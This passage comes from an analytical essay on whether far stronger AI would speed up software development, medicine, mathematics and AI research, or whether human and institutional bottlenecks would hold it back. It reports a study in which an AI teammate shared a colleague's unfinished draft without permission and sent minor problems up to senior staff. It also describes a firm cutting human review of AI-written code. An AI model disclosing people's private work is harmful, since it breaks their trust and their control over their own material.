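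The formula predicts that interactive agents should also have raised releases by about 9%, but the measured increase was 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute such differences to AI's help with later steps, such as summarising changes or pointing out what a reviewer needs to know. They conclude that the bottleneck moves to later steps as AI improves. They also call their model highly stylised, and two constants fitted to five data points do not justify much confidence. Still, the contrast is consistent with the rest of their results and with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most growth in the wider economy came from machines taking on more tasks.

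People did most of the steps that absorbed the gains. They had to decide what to build, fit the new code into the project, review it and prepare it for publication. Users then had to want the product. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not increase either. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are bad or people have no more time for apps than before, and they note that a year may be too short for good products to find an audience.

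These obstacles constrain developers who want other people to install their software. Someone who needs a working program only for private use, to analyse data or to break into a computer, can skip most of the later steps. The gains in the upper rows of the table are a better guide to how much a stronger tool helps that person, though lines of code overstate the help because AI tends to write verbose code.

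### One company's plan to double its output

Companies can also remove steps. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company has accepted into its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

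The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with use, to 1.46 times the original level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and it is unknown whether better AI or something else caused it. The total effect of AI is therefore between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

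The median pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Heavy users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though He and colleagues could not distinguish the 12% increase from zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may account for some of the difference, but the pattern matches that of electric motors, which gave factory owners the best results in new plants.

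Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Review was the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The company dealt with this mainly by having people read less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

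Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, although their number per developer rose. He and colleagues warn that these figures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because this company was keen on AI and did not limit spending. They also measured changes to code but not the value of those changes to customers.

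Human review slowed the company down but was also a safeguard, and managers relaxed it within months once it got in the way of a target. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests they would be more cautious, but its evidence came from fields where mistakes do serious harm, and mistakes in ordinary business software do less. Review has also declined in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. For accounts that it classes as "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review slows AI only as long as people insist on it, so it is a weaker limit on future systems than a drug trial or a shortage of robots.

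### National statistics

Little of this is visible in figures for the whole economy. Output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) puts growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and roughly twice that in the boom of 1995–2004. Single quarters are too erratic to be useful. Newsroom America reported an annualised rate of 1.4% for the second quarter and 3.6% for the third (*US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

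Productivity growth has therefore picked up modestly since the 2010s, but AI is probably not the main cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that most of the pickup came from factors that predate generative AI. Total factor productivity gives even less support for an AI effect. It grew by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their existing staff and equipment, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Fortune (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers saw the same divergence and took it to mean that individuals were working faster but the workforce as a whole had not necessarily become more efficient. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff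 has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that firms are now on the rising part of the J-curve.

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between the two. In November, he called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large" (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). He estimates that data centres and the accompanying stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6%, but this increase comes from people spending money and would be much the same if the AI did nothing useful.

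In July, Furman had estimated that AI had added a total of perhaps half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, Feng (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Furman divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now, because they employ people to work out how to use AI and have so far gained little from it. Most have hardly started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a great deal. If that tenth produced a tenth of national output, half a point overall would mean an average gain of about 5% for them, or somewhat more given the losses in the first group. That is far below the gains the most enthusiastic users describe.

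Surveys disagree about how many firms use AI at all. The Census Bureau found about 17% in March 2026, in a sample made up mostly of small businesses, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. They agree more about how extensively firms use it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, in a February 2026 speech, cited McKinsey's finding that most business users were still experimenting or running pilots. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) compares that share with the 37% of companies that see an effect on profit. Feeling productive is weak evidence of being productive, but this gap is in the same direction as the one between commits and releases.

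None of this tests whether better AI would make a difference. The national figures mainly describe firms that barely use the AI they could already buy. A stronger model makes no difference to a firm that doesn't use it, so the inference holds almost trivially for those firms. The interesting cases are firms where some people use AI as much as they can.

### Small teams in large firms

In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports on companies that had adopted AI aggressively, using accounts from executives in several industries. In almost every one, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year before, quickly finishing work that had taken dozens of people months. The companies as a whole did not boom, but had political infighting and were unsure how to coordinate work when three people can replace a department.

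Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has five such teams of three. If each member does the work of ten people, the company gains the equivalent of 135 extra employees, or a little over 1%. If each does the work of a hundred, it gains nearly 15%, which would be hard to overlook. So either the larger multiples are rare, or much of what these teams produce never becomes output for the company. The evidence consists of executives' stories, with no measurements, and executives may remember the most spectacular team best.

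Mollick's explanation is that AI is still a "single-player" technology, in which one person directs one or many agents. A company that gives AI to 10,000 employees therefore has 10,000 private accounts. Uneven use makes this worse. VentureBeat describes an OpenAI report on its business customers, which found that workers at the 95th percentile sent ChatGPT six times as many messages as the median employee in the same company, though both had the same tools. Message counts measure use, not results, but the gap suggests that buying the software does little to determine how much employees use it.

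Putting AI into teams has had mixed results. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers gave more than 20 teams an AI colleague for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also took minor problems to senior people, and when somebody casually asked about a poster, it shared an unfinished draft that its owner had not wanted anyone to see. Mollick thinks current models understand individuals well but misjudge rank, embarrassment and the unwritten rules of groups.

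### A bottleneck or a missing ability?

The Google study, like nearly everything else in this section, can be read in two ways. One possibility is that people in a firm have to agree with one another, which takes time however clever the software is, so superhuman AI would face the same limits as today's. The other is that current AI lacks particular abilities, such as tact, reliability and learning on the job, and that an AI with them would fit into a team as easily as a good new employee. In that case, the limits would loosen as AI improved, and the small effect of AI so far would be weak evidence of what a much better system would do.

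Code review can reflect both the limits of the AI and the requirements of the institution. A firm may review AI-written code because the AI makes mistakes, because somebody will have to understand the code later, or because a contract requires a human signature. A more reliable AI removes the first reason but not the last. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* includes a term for the amount of AI output that one unit of human review can cover. If that amount grows without limit, review no longer needs people and stops being a bottleneck. The low value of σ describes how code and human effort combine while people are still needed, so it can't be used to predict how long they will be needed.

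The best evidence for the organisational reading comes from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, described by Harvard Business School. All received technical training and access to leading models. A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The first group grew faster. Both groups had the same AI, so a difference in capability cannot explain the result, and knowledge of how to reorganise was evidently scarce. An MIT Sloan comparison supports the same reading, though it covers only two organisations. NE Health, which ran continuing workshops and shared its methods for judging AI tools, had 141 applications in use. LegalCo offered initial training but little afterwards, and did not sustain the same collective effort.

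But startups, like the new plants in the last section, have few old procedures to dismantle. And although the experiment shows that organisation matters at one level of capability, it doesn't show that capability is unimportant.

The strongest evidence for the missing-ability reading is that interactive agents raised releases by more than the autocomplete data predicted. Demirer and colleagues also followed the developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their extra commits levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues infer that better models raised output more than practice did. However, their estimates stop at the end of the year, about five weeks after the release, and developers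 who try something new often have a burst of activity that fades in about that time. The result also applies only to commits, which come early in the chain.

He and his colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their company, output rose with accumulated use, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. This would suggest that practice and reorganisation mattered more than model capability, but the test is weak. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The comparison would also miss any gain that a better model brought to everybody at once, for instance by making automated reviews good enough to replace human ones. Such gains may account for some of the unexplained increase in early 2026.

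On balance, the software evidence partly supports both simple readings. Within a given way of working, better AI soon stops helping. Some of the limits disappear when AI becomes able to take on another step, but others, such as the time people have for new apps, may remain. The evidence covers only the range from autocomplete to agents that were at best approaching the level of skilled professionals, so any conclusion about superhuman systems is an extrapolation.

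A large firm could produce better data by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to its teams and independently choosing half of the teams to reorganise their work. It would need to measure finished products and what customers do with them, because commits and pull requests come too early in the production process. If the newer model made no difference in either half, the bottleneck would limit output regardless of capability, at least over the range between the two models. If the newer model helped even the teams that had not reorganised, a missing ability in the older model would have been the problem. If it helped only the reorganised teams, AI would be following the pattern of the electric motor, and the effect of better models would grow as more firms reorganised.

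A simpler test would examine only the review step. The company described by He and colleagues already accepts many changes that no person has read. Experienced engineers could closely examine a random sample of these changes and repeat this after each new model. If they kept finding serious faults, review would be making up for something the AI cannot yet do. If they found almost none and the firm still held other changes back for a human signature, the delay would come from the firm rather than from the AI's limits.

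## Medicine: diagnosis, drug trials and regulators

The software company that began reading less of its own code didn't need anyone's permission, but a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell drugs or diagnostic devices, and its managers cannot skip that step to meet a target. If slow institutions make a far better AI hardly more useful than a competent one, the effect should be easiest to see in medicine.

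### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The company tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

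*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the simulation. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order particular tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to much the same treatment.

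MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the roles, ordered a brain scan and other tests and wrongly settled on an antibiotic as the cause, at a cost of $3,431. With the roles, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

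The comparison favours the machine in several ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally refer most such patients to specialists. In the 2025 version they averaged 12 minutes per case. The gatekeeper also answers every question accurately and in clinical language, which patients rarely do. None of the journal's cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose one with a disease. Microsoft called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), but a system that outperforms a generalist working alone may be no better than a good hospital.

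Within the simulation, a stronger model made a large difference. With the same simple instructions and without the five roles, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 49% of the hard cases and o3 solved 79%. According to the data in *Science*, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, much of the improvement also came from stronger underlying models. But a system that is right 83% of the time can improve by at most 17 percentage points, so on this measure some compression comes from the task itself and would occur even if hospitals adopted every new model immediately.

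In another test, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends such models for second opinions, especially early on, when doctors know little about the patient. However, in a study from the same month, described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at the earlier step of listing the diseases a doctor should consider.

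Using a good model does not necessarily make a doctor better at diagnosis. In earlier randomised trials, doctors with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. If doctors ignore good advice as readily as bad advice, a better model will help them little more than an adequate one, even if no regulator restricts its use.

### From a correct answer to a treated patient

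Microsoft next plans a hospital study at Beth Israel but has given no start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will test how well the system can triage people in emergency waiting rooms. Even an excellent result would show only that the system's judgements are good, and researchers would still have to find out whether patients did better.

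A company that wants to sell such a system as a diagnostic device then needs approval. Hospitals also have to settle who is liable when a doctor follows incorrect advice from the system or overrules correct advice. Insurers pay for listed services and may not pay for a software opinion. Nori and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out authorisation and reimbursement, as well as waiting times, patients' discomfort and whether the local hospital can perform the test.

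Hospitals must also integrate new tools and train staff to use them. The AI Futures Project describes how a hospital would buy a specialised prediction tool in the 2010s. The medical director would spend long hours in meetings, the hospital would pay the supplier millions of dollars, technicians would connect the tool to the hospital's systems, and doctors would attend training sessions. Large hospitals still proceed cautiously. Mayo Clinic is developing a medical model with Microsoft and will first use it internally, where its own staff can test and refine it. Adoption also depends on resources. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare, but adoption rates are highly uneven around the world.

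Most of these steps would delay a near-human and a superhuman system by about the same amount of time. That postpones the difference between them without reducing it, as with the better versions of a technology in Comin and Mestieri's model. A test that a system can fail can increase the difference. Suppose a regulator accepts a triage tool only if it misses no more than 5% of emergencies. Hospitals would never use a near-human system that misses 8%, but after the delay they would use a superhuman one that misses 2% for all patients. Without the regulator, they would have used both, and the near-human system would have missed six more emergencies in every hundred.

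Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known medical example, a tool sold by the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, shows why such tests exist. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases of this life-threatening reaction to infection and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that safety concerns strongly limit how fast AI can be adopted in high-stakes work, because nobody can foresee every condition under which a complicated model will operate.

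The example is weaker evidence that institutions are slow than it seems. Hospitals were already using the tool when its faults were discovered, so caution had not kept it out. The tool also worked badly, and one that caught nearly all cases with few false alarms might have spread much faster. If so, the slow uptake of prediction tools is due more to their quality than to hospitals' caution. In 2025, the AI Futures Project conceded that good AI tools for predicting sepsis still did not exist.

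### Why drug development takes so long

A correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment. In the preclinical stage of developing a new drug, researchers look for a promising molecule and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a small number of people. In phase 2, doctors give it to patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Finally, a regulator reviews the results. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and the pass rate is lowest in phase 2.

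Teslo (2026), who works on clinical trial policy, writes in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Teslo expects trials and regulation to limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI, and thinks that spending billions on faster preclinical research won't change that.

Teslo's main evidence is Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades. Scientific tools became much more powerful over the same period, so if capability were the main constraint, the number should have risen. Teslo adds two cases in which the science had already succeeded. Adaptimmune, a company that brought two therapies for rare cancers to market, was struggling to survive because developing them had cost so much. Scientists saved an infant known as baby KJ with a custom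 gene-editing therapy, but they cannot easily do the same for the next child because manufacturing is too expensive, partly due to regulatory requirements.

These cases make it hard to believe that cleverer science alone would cure most diseases soon, but they are weaker evidence about the gap between near-human and superhuman AI. The argument from Eroom's law relies on scientific progress as a stand-in for intelligence, as Teslo acknowledges, and more powerful instruments may not have made researchers much better at predicting which molecules will work in people. The law also measures cost. Old drugs stay on the market, so each new one has to improve on a longer list of competitors, which would lower the number of drugs per dollar even if researchers were steadily getting better.

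Teslo notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. One reason is that companies have become better at predicting which drug candidates will work, for instance by using genetics. Another is that they have moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence because patients have few alternatives. To the extent that the first reason explains the change, better knowledge has already helped the same slow system produce more drugs.

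### A limit on speed and a limit on quality

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and the first 4 are preclinical. If near-human AI halves the preclinical work, the drug arrives after 10 years. If superhuman AI finishes that work almost at once, the drug arrives after about 8. The superhuman system is only 1.25 times as fast as the near-human one overall because neither shortens the remaining 8 years, which is Amdahl's law again.

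But a superhuman system might also choose better drug candidates. Suppose companies start 100 projects every year and all of them reach human trials. We can then compare a superhuman system that only works faster with one that also raises the approval rate from 10% to 30%.

| | Near-human AI | Superhuman AI, faster only | Superhuman AI, faster and with better candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to develop a drug | 10 | 8 | 8 |
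| Share of candidates approved | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Total approved after 9 years | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| After 15 years | 50 | 70 | 210 |
| After 30 years | 200 | 220 | 660 |

The number of approved drugs is the same in all three columns for the first eight years. After that, the relative advantage from speed alone shrinks, reaching 10% after 30 years, while the advantage from better candidates stays above threefold. Both superhuman cases have equally long trials and the same number of candidates entering them, so the limit on speed doesn't limit how good the candidates are.

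The threefold gain is a demanding assumption. Suppose 60% of candidates pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, 60% of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of the remainder. Just under 10% of the original candidates would be approved. Tripling that share by improving phase 2 alone would require raising its pass rate from 30% to 90%, so AI would have to eliminate most of the failures at the hardest stage.

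More success in phase 2 would also leave more candidates needing phase 3 trials, which are the largest and most expensive. Of 100 candidates, 54 would reach phase 3 instead of 18. If companies could still afford only 18 of these trials, they would end up with about as many approved drugs as before. Even if every phase 3 trial succeeded and regulators accepted every result, 18 trials would yield 18 drugs instead of about 10. So part of the compression returns if the number of large trials is fixed. That number would probably rise, though, since investors pay more readily for trials that are likely to succeed.

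Better drugs can also be tested in smaller trials. The number of patients required to detect a benefit is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the benefit relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs about a quarter as many patients. At the usual statistical standards, that might mean 100 people in each group instead of 400. Recruitment would take less time, but a required five-year follow-up would not get shorter. Regulators may also want a larger group to look for rare side effects.

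Whether a superhuman AI would develop drugs more successfully than a near-human one depends on how well it could predict what a molecule will do in a human body before anyone has taken it. Teslo argues that trials are more than a formality because they produce human data that nothing else can replace. If nobody has yet collected the facts that determine whether a drug works, a superhuman system cannot deduce them, and its drug candidates may fail almost as often as those of a near-human system. If those facts are already scattered across genetic databases and old trial records, it may find patterns that a near-human system would miss. The history of genetics in drug development suggests that existing data contained some useful information, but it doesn't show how much remains to be found.

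People can also change the trials themselves. Teslo treats China as a natural experiment in faster trials. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals of large Western drug companies, up from zero a decade ago. Chinese biotechnology has surely changed in other ways since then, so faster trials may explain only part of the increase. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents companies from testing drugs by computer simulation. Simulated testing is one reform whose value would depend heavily on the quality of the AI. A regulator has no reason to accept a simulation that is right only as often as a competent scientist's guess, but might accept one that had correctly predicted the results of hundreds of trials. Whether persuasive AI could overcome political resistance to such reforms, as some people at AI companies expect, is a separate question.

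### Doctors who did not wait

Doctors can use AI without waiting for any of this. The AI Futures Project cites a survey from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though the project called it obsolete in 2025. The project does not report the number of doctors surveyed or the exact questions, so "used for clinical decisions" could mean anything from checking a drug interaction once to consulting ChatGPT about every patient. One member of the project, a doctor in the San Francisco area, finds the figure plausible and says that colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything.

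Narayanan and Kapoor generally object to figures of this kind. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The point is fair for medicine, where a ten-second question can prevent a dangerous prescription. But it doesn't show that this happens often, and the randomised trials with GPT-4 give some reason to doubt that it does.

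The figures for prediction tools and for ChatGPT do not conflict, because a hospital decides whether to install a prediction tool, while each doctor decides whether to use ChatGPT. This matters for compression because informal users get a better model as soon as the AI company releases it, while a hospital with a specialised device may have to wait for its supplier to test the new version and for the regulator to accept it. If somebody recorded what informal users asked and what happened next, researchers could learn more from them about whether better models help patients.

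Patients can also consult an AI without a doctor, and then nobody checks the answer. In one evaluation, OpenAI's consumer service ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. It told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, to see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours. A stronger model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, and no institution would reduce the effect of that difference on these patients.

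### People who need no licence

Regulatory approval restrains companies that want to sell a product lawfully. It restrains doctors much less, and it does not restrain someone who wants to make a poison or a pathogen. Most of the seven years of trials go into showing that a drug helps people and does not injure them, which someone who intends harm does not need to show. That person faces only the physical bottleneck of laboratory work.

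A physical bottleneck limits the number of attempts more than the quality of each one. Suppose an attacker can make three attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. If a better AI raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the total rises to 66%, even though the laboratory work is no faster. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a superhuman system would improve an amateur's chances, but AI companies already take the possibility seriously with less capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

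## Mathematics and AI research: work with few outside approvals

The slowest steps in medicine are human trials and regulatory decisions. A mathematical proof needs neither of these, nor a factory, and a computer can check it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from earlier ones. If outside steps keep much better AI from achieving much more than adequate AI, the difference between them should appear almost at once in mathematics.

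### Open problems in 2026

In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. About a year later, AI began to settle questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measured the change by ranking problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many of the top 100 were resolved in each period. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

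The recent rate of 64 a year is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the average since 1992. The comparison probably understates past human achievement, because a problem usually becomes famous by staying open for a long time, and questions that people answer quickly never reach such a list. People also contributed to the recent results, some of which came from mathematicians who relied heavily on AI. These two points fall far short of explaining a 16-fold difference. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just solving the problems that a search for counterexamples can settle.

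On 6 October, OpenAI published the largest batch, 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean exist for 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, an error rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each failure cost as much as each success, the cost per result was about eleven times as high. That is still low compared with the cost of the years that specialists had spent on some of these problems.

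Results on the Riemann hypothesis followed one another quickly. The hypothesis concerns a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros of this function all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. One of OpenAI's papers then proved that a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, contains no zeros. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who contributed first impressions to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

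AI is not equally good at every open problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, had hoped that clearing away the obscure ones would leave a core that shows the limits of human knowledge (Quanta Magazine, 2026). From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). The problems had survived earlier attempts, and a stronger model or a larger budget might do better. But no committee or waiting period lowered the score. In mathematics, institutions do not reduce the difference between the number of theorems a weaker system and a stronger one can prove.

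### Understanding, credit and practical use

Checking a proof is much faster than understanding it. The social media user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, on a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Other specialists had an easier time. Within days, Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that he had recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

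Many mathematicians regard this slower step as the purpose of their work. Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In a separate post, Tao (2026) warned that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach mathematicians nothing. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt does not predict this, but the scenario makes sense only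 if progress means more than accumulating theorems.

Mathematicians have not settled how to assign credit either. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving no credit for work that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to what remains, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation, so the same work would earn less credit as the tools improved.

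Practical use is further off. The proof that cleared a quarter of the Riemann strip makes some randomized algorithms deterministic, but the randomized versions are already fast. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the ideas. Measured by practical effect, the compression claim therefore holds for mathematics so far, because the enormous change between 2025 and 2026 in which theorems AI can prove has made very little difference to anyone outside the field.

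Aaronson makes an exception for the case where people leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. That has already begun within mathematics. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in OpenAI's batch cite the result on the Riemann strip, so AI was building on it before most mathematicians had heard of it. An AI can move on to the next theorem without waiting for people to understand the last one, though people who want to use a theorem themselves still have to wait.

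### The developer as the first user

AI research needs as few outside approvals as mathematics, and its results can be used immediately. If a company's AI finds a better way to train models, the company can use it to train the next model, which may then be better at finding further improvements. People call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project's argument that ordinary diffusion limits hardly apply to AI companies is strongest here. A developer's own staff can start using a model months before any customer, and they know better than anyone what it can do. The people building the AI have much of the firm's tacit knowledge, and much of the work consists of code and experiments on computers the company already owns. The fourth bottleneck, physical experiment, remains in the form of large training runs, but nobody has to refit a factory or wait for a drug to act.

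Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But in its August risk report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast. The company had also become less sure of this estimate, because its models had begun to reach the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

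Anthropic shows the same pattern as the software firms, even though it has strong reasons and ample means to avoid it. If AI had cut the time for its part of the work to zero and research still ran less than twice as fast, then by Amdahl's law the remaining steps must have taken more than half of the original time. The Decoder reports that one of those steps, human code review, had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

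AI's share of code is a poor measure of its share of research, so Anthropic also tried to measure research directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. For this estimate, staff divided the work into 378 task categories and weighted each by the time employees spend on it. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had taken over each category.

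Anthropic used its own product to grade its progress, which may have inflated the figure. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Claude also worked under human supervision on the tasks it "led". The weights could bias the figure downward if they follow current working hours, because a task would then count for less as AI reduced the time people spent on it. The level is therefore doubtful. The rise is harder to dismiss if Anthropic applied the same method in both months, since a constant bias is unlikely to make a flat trend look this steep.

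### Tasks and the research process

Narayanan replies to such figures that automating tasks does not automate the process they belong to. Somebody still has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to test this with CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group that gives AI agents long, realistic projects instead of benchmark questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the group's first experiment, in which an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, when it could no longer locate some credentials it had stored.

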